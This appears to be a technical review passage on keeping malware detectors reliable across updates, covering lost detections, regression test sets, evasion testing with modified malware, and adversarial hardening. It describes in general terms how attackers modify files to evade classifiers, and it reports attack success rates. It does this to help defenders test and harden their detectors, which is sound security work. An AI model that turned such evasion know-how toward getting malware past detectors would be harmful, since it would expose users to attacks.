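On ELSA, the penalty reduced the detections lost to fine-tuning by two thirds. For every 1,000 malicious apps, the average update lost about 21 fewer detections, and the model missed only three more apps in total. On TESSERACT, for every 1,000 malicious apps, the average update lost about 12 fewer detections, but the model missed 36 more apps in total. The penalty reduced detection more on later malware, from 70.8 to 61.9 percent in the TESSERACT forward test.

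The pull towards the old model probably explains much of this downside. If the old model called a new trojan benign, the label pushes the new model to detect it, while the α part of the penalty pushes the new model to call it benign too. The new model therefore keeps more of the old detections but learns fewer new ones. It also raises fewer false alarms, which is why its F1 score on past TESSERACT apps fell by less than a point.

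A low negative flip rate can be misleading by itself. With the larger neural network, the penalty reduced negative flips from 7.08 to 3.35 percent, but the detection rate also fell, from 76.3 to 63.9 percent. A company that never changed its model would have no negative flips, but it would miss more new malware every month.

The penalty does not always reduce detection performance. With fine-tuning on ELSA, it raised the linear model's F1 score from 80.7 to 85.6 percent and reduced lost malware from 6.13 to 1.71 percent. For the small neural network, Learning without Forgetting combined with replay may be the better choice. Without the penalty, it lost roughly half as much malware as fine-tuning on both collections and detected almost as much.

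Ghiani and colleagues conclude that preserving old detections matters more where attackers reuse old malware, while adapting to new malware matters more where old samples quickly become obsolete. They assume correct labels in their experiments, but a company with unreliable labels could also preserve wrong verdicts.

### Reducing new errors in decision-tree models

Krisiloff tested two ways to reduce negative flips in LightGBM, using Windows files from 2017. Ordinary retraining on the original data and the model's later mistakes produced 246 new errors. Keeping the old model's 1,000 trees and training 100 more on the same data produced 113, with accuracy almost unchanged at 99.34 percent. This method works only if the old and new models use the same features.

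The other approach builds a new model but gives less weight to training files that the old model misclassified. It adapts earlier research such as *Launch and Iterate*, which proposed keeping a new classifier close to the previous one. Mandiant's *Churn-aware machine learning for cybersecurity threat detection*, a patent on the method, gives the weight of a misclassified file as

w = α − β × |0.5 − old score|

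These α and β are unrelated to the weights in positive-congruent training. Krisiloff set α to 0.9 and β to 0.6. A malicious file that the old model missed with a score of 0.45 gets a weight of 0.87, while one with a score of 0.01 gets about 0.61. Correctly classified files keep a weight of 1. The share of test files with new errors fell from 0.12 to 0.09 percent, and accuracy rose to 99.38 percent.

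Krisiloff suggests that accuracy improved because some of the files given less weight had wrong labels. But the same rule gives the least weight to malware that the old model most confidently classified as benign, which may include successful evasions. Analysts should therefore confirm the labels of such files and restore full weight to those that are malicious. The test used files from later months, and Krisiloff did not separate missed malware from false alarms, so the results do not show how much old malware would still be detected with either method.

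### Lost detections in commercial products

Commercial antivirus products also stop detecting known malware. For *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses*, Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues (2020) collected malware between August 2017 and December 2018 and had VirusTotal rescan new samples every day for 30 days. Every product stopped detecting some malware during the rescans. In the worldwide collection of Windows malware, detection fell by 4 percentage points from one day to the next.

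More than half of the Windows samples lost at least one product's detection at some point. Over 90 percent of these had recovered by day 30, but the researchers counted a sample as recovered if the share of products detecting it was at least as high as on any earlier day. So if one product stopped detecting a sample and another started, the sample could count as recovered while the first product's customers remained exposed.

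Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, tracked the verdicts of 65 antivirus engines on 14,423 Windows files for more than a year. They recorded about 2.57 million changes of verdict, 67 percent of which coincided with an engine update. About 68 percent of all the changes were part of reversals in which an engine changed its verdict and changed it back the next day.

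The researchers had not confirmed which of these files were malicious, so a change from malicious to benign might have corrected a false alarm. Neither study can separate the effect of a machine-learning update from the effect of changes to signatures or other rules, and products on VirusTotal can differ from the versions customers install. The studies therefore show that updates make commercial products' verdicts unstable, but not how much of the instability comes from continual learning.

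### Building a regression test set

A regression test set is a collection of files that a company runs through every new model to check for lost detections and new false alarms. It should include malware from every period and family that still matters to customers, with a minimum number of files per family. Botacin and colleagues found that products detected trojans much more often than banking malware, and an overall detection rate would hide that difference. The set also needs long-established benign programs.

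The company should keep these files out of training, along with near-identical copies. Otherwise, the test would partly measure whether the model had memorised particular files. A separate collection of files used in training is still worth checking, because models can stop detecting those too.

A small sample can reveal a large loss of detection but cannot rule out a small one. If the new model still detects all *n* files in a random sample of malware that the old model detected, it could still miss up to about 3/*n* of such malware, at 95 percent confidence. That limit is about 10 percent for 30 files from one family and 0.1 percent for 3,000. Many variants are almost copies of one another, so files from one family often provide less evidence than the same number of independent files would.

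For each file, the company should record the hash, family, date, label and label source, along with each model's score and verdict. It should also record a unique identifier for each model, not just its version number. In the data collected by Zhu and colleagues, 58 percent of verdict changes followed an engine update that left the version number the same. Another 15 percent occurred when neither the update date nor the version number had changed, so testers should repeat a scan before attributing a changed verdict to the new model.

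Testers should run each model alone, at the threshold customers use or will use. If the new model misses more malware, they can compare the models again at the same false-positive rate. This shows whether the new model misses more mainly because its threshold is higher or because it is worse at distinguishing malware from benign files.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor can miss gradual losses. Suppose three updates in a row each lose a different 1 percent of the malware and regain none of it. Each comparison shows a loss of 1 percent, although the latest model misses 3 percent that the original detected. The company should therefore also count malware files that any earlier release detected but the new model misses.

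Some apparent losses will be corrections of old labels. Haque and colleagues report that 24 of 44,383 Android apps from 2013 once labelled as malware now count as benign. Such apps are a small share of the archive but may be more common among the files the new model no longer detects, because a better model would rightly call them benign. Analysts can save time by first checking the files whose verdicts changed. *Deployment of Machine Learning Models for Discernment of Threats* (2017), a patent filing, describes a similar process in which software finds files on which two model versions disagree, and a human verdict takes precedence where one exists.

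Once analysts have confirmed the lost malware, they should group it by family. Twenty losses across twenty large families may be isolated errors, but twenty in one small family may mean that the model no longer recognises that family. In that case, the company needs to restore the model's detection of the family as well as add the lost files to its block list.

The company should add new malware to the test set after each period, once the labels have stopped changing. It should keep old families in the set even after they become rare, since they can return. If the company repairs the model by training it on a file it had stopped detecting, that file should be replaced in the test set with a different variant from the same family. Developers will also fit an update to the test if they keep adjusting it until it passes, so the company should hold back a second set and use it only on the final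 candidate.

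## Testing the new model on modified malware

An update can make malware easier to disguise without changing any verdicts on unmodified files, so testers also have to modify malware and run it through both the old and new models.

### A test procedure

1. Describe the attacker. Write down what the attacker knows about the model, which parts of a file the attacker can change, and the budget, which is the amount of change allowed.
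2. Set each model's threshold by its false-positive rate on benign files that neither model trained on.
3. Collect old malware from the regression test set and recent malware, all of it kept out of training. Record both models' verdicts on the unmodified files.
4. Modify the files within the budget. Check that each one still works and that the features the model receives have changed.
5. Run the same modified files through the old and new models.
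6. Repeat the attack against the new model with the same budget, so that the changes fit that model.

Running the same modified files through both models shows what happens if attackers reuse malware they prepared for the old model. Modifying malware again, this time to evade the new model, shows what attackers could do after studying it.

Which model looks more robust can depend on how many features the attacker is allowed to change. *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) tested an undefended Android classifier and seven defended ones against an attacker with full knowledge of each. Two of the strongest were AT-MaxMA, a neural network trained on modified malware, and PAD-SMA, which adds a second detector that looks for modified files. When the attacker could change up to 10 features, 23.3 percent of attacks succeeded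 against AT-MaxMA and 36.3 percent against PAD-SMA. With no limit on changes, attacks succeeded slightly more often against AT-MaxMA (96.6 percent) than against PAD-SMA (94.6 percent). Testers should therefore try several limits, including small ones that require little effort from an attacker.

Raising the detection threshold reduces false alarms but makes evasion easier. In the invented linear example from earlier, a file with a score of 2.0 needs seven benign-looking additions to fall below a threshold of 0. If the company raises the threshold to 1.0, four are enough. A fair comparison therefore tests both models at the same false-positive rate, and preferably at more than one. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) tested Windows detectors at three false-positive rates. In the Android tests by Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, PAD-SMA flagged 10.4 percent of benign apps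 and the undefended network only 3.1 percent, so some of PAD-SMA's advantage may come from flagging more files of every kind.

### Measuring the result

Attack success rate is the share of correctly detected malware that the model misses after modification:

attack success rate = (malware detected before modification and missed after it) / (malware detected before modification)

Accuracy under attack is the share of all modified files that the model classifies correctly. If testers modify only malware, it is simply the detection rate on modified files. Provided that no modification turns a missed file into a detected one,

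accuracy under attack = detection rate before modification × (1 − attack success rate)

The two measures can give conflicting results for an update, because each model's attack success rate covers only the malware that model detected before the files were modified.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Detected before modification | 800 | 900 |
| Of these, missed after modification | 80 | 126 |
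| Attack success rate | 10% | 14% |
| Detected after modification | 720 | 774 |
| Attack success rate on the 780 files both models detected | 9.0% | 7.7% |

The attack success rate is higher against the new model, but the new model also detects more modified malware. It detects 120 files that the old model missed, and 66 of these evade it once modified, perhaps because their scores were only just above the threshold. On the 780 files that both models detected, the new model is slightly harder to evade. Testers should report the attack success rate for these shared files and list the 20 files that the new model missed before any modification, since the shared comparison leaves them out.

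Even a shared rate can hide files that have become easier to disguise, because gains on other files offset them. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* counts these as robustness negative flips. The researchers attack each model separately with the same budget and calculate

robustness negative flip rate = (samples for which the attack fails on the old model and succeeds on the new one) / (all samples tested)

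In tests on seven image classifiers, the rate was roughly 2 to 6 percent, even when the new classifier resisted alterations better on average.

In one of their image-classifier updates, positive-congruent training, the penalty that reduces lost detections of unmodified files, cut ordinary negative flips from 3.27 to 1.12 percent but raised robustness negative flips from 5.25 to 40.35 percent. The developers had trained these classifiers to resist altered images, and further training on unaltered images undid much of that resistance. A malware classifier that never had such training has less resistance to lose, but a company that uses the penalty still cannot treat fewer negative flips as evidence that the new model will also catch modified copies. *Updating Windows Malware Detectors* (2024) warns of the opposite problem, in which a new model resists modified files better but misclassifies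 threats that the old model caught.

### Older models and modified apps

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (May 2026) examined how resistance to modified files changes over many years. It used KronoDroid, a collection of Android apps from 2008 to 2020. One part contains 41,382 malicious and 36,755 benign apps that ran on real phones, and the other contains 28,745 malicious and 35,246 benign apps that ran on an emulator, software that imitates a phone. The models used either 166 static features, which record permissions and intents (requests for another component to do something), or how often the app made each of 288 system calls while running.

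The researchers trained models in three ways:

- **Same-year:** train and test on different apps from one year, which gives a baseline.
- **Cross-year:** train on one year and test on other years without updating.
- **Expanding-window:** retrain on all apps up to a given year and test on later ones, which is cumulative retraining.

The researchers used seven types of model: random forests and gradient boosting (which both combine decision trees), a nearest-neighbour classifier and four kinds of neural network. They worked out changes on a substitute, a simple linear model trained on the same data, and applied them to the apps' features, without ever attacking the seven models directly. This represents an attacker who knows the company's training data and features but nothing about its model.

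The main attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), calculates which features most affect the substitute's error and changes them in a single step. It could change up to nine static features and changed between four and five on average. For system calls, the researchers let each feature change by at most one call.

Accuracy under attack fell as the gap between training and test years grew. The researchers measured the loss in accuracy relative to the same-year baseline and calculated the rank correlation between this loss and the gap, which would be 1 if every longer gap brought a larger loss. The correlation was 0.76 on the emulator and 0.69 on phones for static features, and 0.68 and 0.56 for system calls.

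Part of this loss comes from ordinary drift, because the models also became less accurate on unmodified apps. In several settings, but not all, accuracy fell more steeply on modified malware than on unmodified apps, particularly for static features and early training years. The study suggests that drift moves later apps closer to the boundary between malware and benign apps, so smaller changes can push them across, but it did not measure those distances.

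The next table compares training on one year with retraining on all past years. All figures are percentages except the last column, which gives the loss in percentage points.

| Features and device | Training data | Accuracy on unmodified apps | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate | Loss from same-year baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, emulator | One year | 80.7 | 49.8 | 22.2 | 10.5 |
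| Static, emulator | All past years | 82.7 | 56.3 | 25.6 | 3.6 |
| Static, phones | One year | 86.1 | 59.6 | 18.2 | 9.6 |
| Static, phones | All past years | 87.4 | 61.5 | 23.6 | 1.4 |
| System calls, emulator | One year | 74.3 | 72.8 | 0.3 | 18.0 |
| System calls, emulator | All past years | 60.5 | 57.2 | 3.1 | 22.7 |
| System calls, phones | One year | 78.2 | 77.3 | 0.2 | 16.9 |
| System calls, phones | All past years | 69.3 | 66.6 | 2.6 | 18.7 |

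The study concludes that retraining on all past data reduces the loss but does not eliminate it. The table supports this for static features but not for system calls, where the loss grew and the models became less accurate even on unmodified apps. The researchers suggest that old data can dilute what a model learns about recent apps.

The improvement for static features on phones is also smaller than it looks in the last column. The loss shrank by 8.2 points, but accuracy under attack rose by only 1.9 points. Each training method's loss is measured from its own same-year baseline, and cumulative retraining seems to have had a lower one, which makes its loss smaller for the same accuracy under attack. Attack success rose in all four comparisons, so a company that looked only at that measure would conclude that retraining had made its model easier to evade.

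According to the formulas, accuracy under attack in any single test must be at least the ordinary accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that fail. For the first row, that minimum would be about 63 percent, but the table lists 49.8 percent. Taking medians over many tests could explain the mismatch, so it is safer to compare figures within a column.

The researchers also checked whether retraining helped only because it added more data. They drew a sample from all past years that was about the size of a single year's data. For static features on the emulator, the loss was 6.8 points with this sample, 10.5 with one year and 3.6 with the full archive. Training on only the latest three years also gave a loss of 10.5. Variety across years therefore seems to help as well as quantity. This is encouraging for replay, though the study did not test it.

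The study did not test continual learning. Fine-tuning discards the old data that cumulative retraining keeps, so a fine-tuned model could lose more resistance, but these results cannot show how much. The researchers made only feature-space changes and built no working apps. Their formulas also cover all test apps, so the rates count benign apps flagged as malware as well as malware classified as benign, and only the latter helps an attacker.

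The correlations may also partly reflect something peculiar to the earliest training years, because the longest gaps all involve those years. In data from 2008 to 2020, for example, only a model trained on 2008 can have a twelve-year gap. Two other limitations are that the newest apps in the collection are six years old and that the attacks came from one simple substitute model.

### When rounding erases the attack

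The same study ran a second attack, SPSA, which estimates useful changes by trying small random ones on the substitute model. SPSA's success rate was zero in every cross-year setting the researchers checked. These results alone would have made the models seem immune to SPSA.

The attack had failed for another reason. SPSA produces fractional values, but a static feature has to be 0 or 1, so the researchers rounded its output to valid values. If the attack raises a feature from 0 to 0.3, rounding returns it to 0 and the model receives the original app. The researchers counted the changes before and after this step:

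| Features and device | Static features changed by SPSA before rounding | After rounding | Share of SPSA's changes removed | SPSA success rate | FGSM success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, emulator | 9 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 22.2% |
| Static, phones | 9 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 18.2% |
| System calls, emulator | – | – | 97.1% | 0% | 0.3% |
| System calls, phones | – | – | 43.4% | 0% | 0.2% |

For static features, the test had compared each app with itself, so the researchers kept SPSA only as a diagnostic and based their conclusions on FGSM.

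Similar caution applies to FGSM's low success rate on system calls. Its changes survived rounding, but the limit of one call per feature kept them tiny. A real program could make many extra calls while it runs, so the result is weak evidence of how well models based on system calls would resist a determined attacker.

The method of rounding also affects an attack's success rate. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi took an attack that spreads many small changes over an app's features and rounded its output in different ways, keeping the models and the underlying attack the same. Against the undefended network, the best of the usual rounding methods gave a success rate of 49.45 percent. Applying the largest changes first and checking the verdict after each one raised the rate to 100 percent. Against PAD-SMA, the same switch raised it from 8.25 to 36.82 percent.

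A tester can catch this kind of error by extracting the features again from every modified file and counting how many differ from the original. If the count is zero, the file does not belong in the results. Running the attack on a model known to be weak also helps, since an attack that cannot fool that model is unlikely to be a useful test of a stronger one.

### Attacks prepared for another model

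An attack that changes the features can still be a poor test if it ignores part of the defense. When Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked PAD-SMA's classifier and ignored its second detector, only 3.32 percent of attacks succeeded. When they adapted the attack to pass both parts, 94.56 percent succeeded. In earlier tests, 15 other attacks had success rates below 16.55 percent, even with no limit on the number of changes.

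An update can also make a model look safer than it is, because malware modified to evade the old model may fail against the new one only until an attacker adapts it. *REPLICANT* (2026) followed detectors for three years but used attacks fixed in the detectors' training period, so its figures may understate what an adapting attacker could achieve. Even so, attack success rose to about 19 percent when the researchers updated a hardened model by ordinary active learning. That rise is enough reason to repeat the test after every update.

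Testing only on modified files that fooled the old model introduces another bias. The old model detects none of these files, so almost any replacement looks like an improvement. Testers should also include all the modified files that the old model caught.

Testing the model against one attack does not show how well it will resist others. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, defences built against one of two attacks gave no protection from the other. A company should therefore test with at least one attack that it did not use to train the model.

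### Test data from the future

Time leakage occurs when a model learns from information that would not have been available at the time the test represents. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi divided apps from 2011 to 2018 at random, so a model could train on a 2018 variant and then be tested on a modified version of a related 2015 app. The random split does not invalidate their comparison of attacks, but their results do not show how the models would handle modified copies of malware that appeared after training.

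Modified files can cause leakage when testing an update. If the original of a modified file is in the new model's training data but not in the old model's, the new model may do better simply because it was trained on a near-identical file. Randomly splitting the modified copies between training and test sets has the same effect, since two copies of one file can end up in different sets.

Testers should divide the original files by date and group related variants before modifying anything. They should choose the features and threshold using only data available before the release date. The attacker's substitute model needs a cut-off as well, because training it on later files would give the attacker information that wasn't yet available. The test should still include old malware, but testers should keep its results separate from those for malware first seen after training.

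### Thirty Windows detectors compared

Most of the Android results above come from changes to features. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) instead altered Windows programs in ways designed to keep them working. They trained 30 detectors on the same collection of about 750,000 files from 2017 or earlier, and set thresholds at a false-positive rate of 1 percent where the model's design allowed it.

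For the attacks, the researchers took 5,000 programs from the test portion of that collection. Each attack could query its target up to 500 times and either replaced bytes that do not affect the program or inserted extra content, sometimes several megabytes. They then plotted the share of modified malware that each model still detected against the number of bytes changed. The area under the resulting curve, divided by its maximum, gives a robustness score from 0 to 1.

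They also tested the models on about 43,500 unmodified files dated 2019 to 2022. The table gives F1 scores for unmodified files and the robustness score for modified ones.

| Model | What it reads | Files from the training period | Later files | Robustness to modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT (decision trees) | Extracted features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn | First 100 KB | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
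| NGramConv | First 500 KB | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| MalConv | First 2 MB | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| ResNet18 | The file as an image | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

EMBER GBDT and MalConv performed equally well on files from the training period, but they differed greatly on later files and on modified ones. NGramConv held up better over time than most of the other models but had almost no resistance to modification. A company that chose its model by ordinary accuracy, or even by accuracy over time, could therefore pick one that is easy to evade.

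Models with similar robustness scores can behave differently, and the score is not the share of modified files that a model catches. EMBER GBDT resisted the attacks better until they had added a few megabytes, after which BBDnn did better. BBDnn reads only the start of each file, so some of the added content never reached it. Its score may partly reflect attacks that changed parts of the file it doesn't read, much as SPSA's zero reflected changes that rounding had removed.

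Some of the other scores may be too generous. Ponte and colleagues' "certifiable" models combine many predictions on parts or altered copies of a file to guarantee resistance to small changes. The researchers lacked the computing power to attack these models directly, so they tested them only with files prepared against other models, and most certifiable models still scored poorly. The dates of the later files are also uncertain because they come from the programs' own timestamps, which malware authors can falsify. Only a third of the files were on VirusTotal, where the researchers could look for another date.

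*EXE-Bench* measures ageing and evasion separately. All the modified files come from the period the models trained on, and no model receives an update, so the benchmark cannot show whether an older or updated model is easier to evade. A company could find out by adding modified files from each later period and running the same attacks before and after every update. Retraining EMBER GBDT on 600,000 files takes about four minutes once their features are ready, so for a model of this kind, most of the extra work would be preparing and checking the modified files.

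## Making the new model harder to evade

If modified malware gets past the new model too easily, the company can harden the model before releasing it. The usual method is adversarial training, which adds modified malware to the training data. This can work very well against the changes used in training, but it may give no protection against others and can itself make the model miss malware it previously detected. A company can also leave its model unchanged and add a second model behind it, or restrict the model so that adding content to a file never lowers the file's malware score.

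### Adversarial training

Each step of adversarial training has two parts. The algorithm searches for the permitted change to each training file that raises the model's error the most. It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error on these modified files, which keep their correct labels. Training as a whole looks for the parameters θ that minimise

average over training files of [ maximum over permitted δ of error(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

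where *x* stands for the file's features, *y* for its label and δ for the change. The choice of permitted changes matters a great deal, because the model learns to resist only those.

With a neural network, the search can follow the gradient of the error, which is quick. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) explain in *How to Train your Antivirus* that this suits images better than malware, because the features it produces rarely correspond to a working program. The model may therefore learn to resist files that nobody could build. Training against one kind of change can also weaken a model against other kinds. The paper recommends training on all the changes that attackers can really make, and only those.

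The researchers tried this on a type of neural network that is used in a well-known antivirus product and reads reports of what programs do when they run. They trained a software agent by trial and error to edit the reports of malicious programs until the network classified them as benign. The agent could add entries and replace some, such as file names, but it could not remove any, because removing behaviour from a program usually requires its source code. After several rounds of attack and retraining, the attack success rate fell from about 100 percent to about 0.

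Editing reports also made the method practical. A full training session took about 45 hours, whereas building and running every modified program would have taken about seven years on the same equipment. But the malware came from only three families, and the result covers only the listed changes. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues prove that a model's resistance to these changes equals the failure rate of the best possible attacker, but an agent that fails may not be that attacker.

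*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) covers text classification, botnet detection and malware classification. It reports that unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, can harden a model against realistic attacks, but only under specific conditions.

### Why protection may not carry over to new malware

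Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same verdict on a training file and on modified versions of it. New malware can have quite different features, and the model has not been trained on modified versions of that malware. Fine-tuning the model in later updates is also a problem because it changes the parameters that provided the protection.

*Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (2024) reports that when neural networks learn new tasks, they easily lose the resistance to adversarial attacks they gained on earlier data. Replaying stored samples from earlier data does not fully solve this. *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (2023) attributes the loss to having few stored samples and many new ones, which makes the model fit the new data too closely. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (2023) reports that adversarial training speeds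 up forgetting, and that having only a small store of old samples makes adversarial training less effective. These three papers study models that learn new tasks or classes in stages, so the effect may be smaller for a classifier that only labels software as malicious or benign.

In *Updating Windows Malware Detectors*, Kozák and colleagues retrained a decision-tree model for detecting Windows malware from scratch on its original data plus benign programs and 119,411 modified malicious ones. All the files dated from 2021 or earlier. With thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the retrained model detected 98.2 percent of modified malware from that period, and the original model detected 91.2 percent. On modified malware from 2022 to 2024, the retrained model detected only 51.8 percent, while the original detected 69.6 percent. A company that tested the retrained model only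 on files from the training period would have released a model that detected less of the later modified malware than the one it replaced.

### Hardening a Windows detector every month

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, published by Li, Akil and Bertino in April 2026, combines adversarial training with monthly updates. The detector, AdvDA (adversarial domain adaptation), turns each Windows program into an image and classifies the image with a neural network. In the name, "adversarial" refers to two networks trained against each other, not to malware authors.

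One network reduces each image to 512 features. Another, the discriminator, tries to tell from these features whether a file comes from the old period or the new one, and training adjusts the first network to make that difficult. If the two periods look alike in these features, a classifier that learned mostly from old files should also work on new ones. Training minimises

total error = error on old files + λ₁ × error on new files + λ₂ × difference between the periods

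with λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0.02. The last term is larger when the discriminator can tell the periods apart.

The old training files dated from March to May 2024. Each month from July to November, Li and colleagues updated the detector on these files and 500 labelled files from that month, then tested it on the following month's malware. They did not reuse each month's 500 files in later updates. In the test months, 35 to 50 percent of malware families had not appeared the month before.

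The researchers considered two attackers. The first has full access to the model and slightly changes every pixel of a malicious program's image. This pixel attack does not have to produce a working file. The second attacker knows only what type of features the model uses, and submits programs to see their scores. This program attack modifies real files without changing what they do and enlarges them by at most 5 percent.

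The pixel attack always succeeded against the undefended detector, while the program attack succeeded 12.9 percent of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the program attack's low success rate partly to the image network, which tends to ignore small, isolated changes. The same attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against MalConv, which reads raw bytes, so a company with a different kind of model cannot count on a similarly low rate.

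To harden the detector, the researchers trained each month's updated version further on modified files. Against small pixel changes, attack success fell to 28.6 percent when they modified only the new month's files, and to 3.2 percent when they modified the old ones as well. When the attacker could make changes four times as large, attack success against the more resistant model rose to 75.9 percent.

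The table gives averages over the five test months and three false-positive rates (0.5, 1 and 2 percent). The middle columns show attack success.

| Files used for hardening | Large pixel changes | Program attack | Unmodified malware detected | Hours per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 |
| Old and new, small pixel changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 |
| Old and new, large pixel changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 |
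| New only, modified programs | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 |
| Old and new, modified programs | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 |

Training a model against one attack did not reliably protect it against the other. Models trained on modified programs failed against every pixel attack, and models trained on pixel changes resisted the program attack about as well as the undefended detector.

Modifying old programs as well as new ones lowered the success rate of the program attack from 5.1 to 3.2 percent. But the model's detection rate for unmodified malware was 32 to 44 points lower than the undefended detector's, depending on the false-positive rate. Each update also took 76.8 times as long, with nearly all the extra time spent attacking the old files. In this variant, the modified programs replaced the old malware in the training data. Keeping the originals as well might have reduced the drop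 in detection, but the researchers did not test that.

The tests used only malware that all nine models in the study had detected before modification, between 54 and 541 files per test. This makes the comparison fair, but it probably leaves out many files with scores near the threshold, which are easier to disguise. It also makes the variant hardened on both old and new programs look better than it is. If the attack success rates in the table applied to all the malware each model detected, that variant would catch only about 30 percent of modified malware, compared with 66 percent for the variant hardened on new programs and 61 percent for the undefended detector.

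Li and colleagues suggest running two models, each hardened against one attack, and flagging a file if either model flags it. They have not tested this. Two models that each flag 1 percent of benign files would together flag between 1 and 2 percent, so the company might have to raise both thresholds and miss more malware.

The researchers in this study repeated the hardening each month, so it adds work to every update. They did not test whether a hardened model stays hardened after an ordinary update. *REPLICANT* found that attacks succeeded more often after ordinary updates, which suggests that some of the protection would wear off.

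### Keeping resistance on particular files

A new model can be harder to evade on average and still miss a modified file that its predecessor caught. The old model may classify every version of a malicious file that an attacker could make as malware, while the new model classifies a few of them as benign.

*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, by Angioni and colleagues, describes an update to an image recognition model that reduced the share of images an attacker could get misclassified from 41.55 to 40.65 percent. The net reduction was small because about 7.2 percent of images became resistant to attack while 6.3 percent became vulnerable.

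The method that Angioni and colleagues propose uses three models: the old one, a more robust replacement, and a copy of the replacement that receives further training. For each training image, the algorithm searches for the alteration that makes the following total largest, then adjusts the copy to reduce it:

total error = γ × error against the label + α × difference from the replacement + β × *c* × difference from the old model

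All three terms refer to the altered image. The value of *c* is 1 if the old model classifies that image correctly and 0 otherwise, so the copy follows the old model only where the old model was right. The weights γ, α and β add up to 1.

The researchers tested ten updates among seven robust image classifiers, using 2,000 test images. They compared their method with three alternatives: simply switching to the replacement, positive-congruent training (which penalises departures from the old model's correct answers), and a version of positive-congruent training that uses altered images. The figures below are percentages averaged over the ten updates.

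| Update method | Unaltered images misclassified | Images misclassified under attack | Negative flips | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the replacement | 12.1 | 39.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Positive-congruent training | 7.4 | 54.3 | 1.3 | 16.0 |
| The same, on altered images | 9.5 | 43.6 | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| Robustness-congruent training | 10.4 | 39.5 | 1.9 | 4.7 |

Robustness-congruent training helped mainly by reducing ordinary negative flips by a third without the severe loss of resistance that positive-congruent training caused. It kept nearly all the replacement's resistance. The method was designed to reduce robustness negative flips, but these fell by only 0.18 percentage points on average, or about four of the 2,000 images, and rose in three of the ten updates.

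Angioni and colleagues also prove that a penalty of this kind does not stop a model from converging on the best permitted solution as the training data grows. The proof assumes that training and test samples come from the same distribution, which concept drift violates. Angioni and colleagues expect the same problem in malware detection but have not tested the method there. A malware version would need modified programs instead of altered pixels. The method also currently works only with models that can learn by gradient descent, which excludes decision trees.

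### An add-on that leaves the main model unchanged

Kozák and colleagues propose a way to harden a detector without retraining it. Their add-on, EXE-scanner, is a decision-tree model trained on 100,000 benign programs and 119,411 malicious programs that they modified with seven existing attack tools. It checks only files that the main model has classified as benign, and it can reclassify them as malware. It never overrules a detection, so adding it cannot cause the system to miss malware that the main model catches, provided that the main model and its threshold stay the same.

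The researchers compared the add-on with two forms of adversarial training: fine-tuning the main model on the add-on's data and the full retraining described earlier. The test files from the training period included 16,323 malicious programs, most of them modified. "Lost" is the number of these that the original model detected and the hardened system missed.

| System | Modified malware detected, at 1% false positives | Lost | Modified malware detected, at 0.1% false positives | Lost |
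|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.2% | – | 52.4% | – |
| With EXE-scanner | 97.3% | 0 | 78.0% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 97.8% | 31 | 64.7% | 64 |
| Fully retrained | 98.2% | 169 | 87.0% | 630 |

At the stricter false-positive rate, the fully retrained model detected the largest share of the modified malware but lost 3.9 percent of all malicious test files. Training the add-on took 290 seconds, compared with 24 for fine-tuning and 1,374 for full retraining, not counting the time to make the modified programs.

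Kozák and colleagues also paired the add-on with ten commercial antivirus products on VirusTotal. On their own, the products detected 76.1 to 97.2 percent of the modified malware. With the add-on at a strict threshold, they detected 89.2 to 98.1 percent and raised no new false alarms among 24,202 benign files.

Most of these tests used malware modified to evade some other model. When the researchers directed the attacks at the main model and add-on together, the pair detected 99 percent of files from one attack tool but only 18 percent from another. When that second tool was aimed at the main model alone, the add-on had raised detection from 9 to 90 percent.

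The add-on detects traces that the tools leave, such as extra sections or an unusually large file size. Attackers who learn this may be able to avoid leaving these traces, and the researchers warn that a large benign program could set off a false alarm.

The add-on also became outdated quickly. On modified malware from 2022 to 2024, with thresholds unchanged, it raised detection only from 69.6 to 69.7 percent at the looser threshold. Fine-tuning raised it to 77.9 percent but lost 45 detections. The company would therefore have to update the add-on, but the add-on's guarantee covers only the step of adding it, so a new version could miss files that only the previous version caught. The main model also needs updates for drift, and the add-on does nothing to preserve that model's earlier detections.

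### Detectors that added content cannot fool

In the earlier linear example, each benign-looking addition lowered a file's score by 0.3. If training forbade negative weights, no addition could lower the score. A model is monotonic if raising one or more features never lowers its score. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) explains when monotonicity gives a guarantee.

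Let *P* be a malicious program and *P′* a version that the attacker can make from it. The function φ turns a program into features, *f* turns features into a score, and τ is the threshold. The guarantee requires two conditions:

1. No permitted change lowers any feature, so φ(P) ≤ φ(P′).
2. The model is monotonic, so *f* never falls when no feature falls.

If the model detects the original, then

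f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ τ

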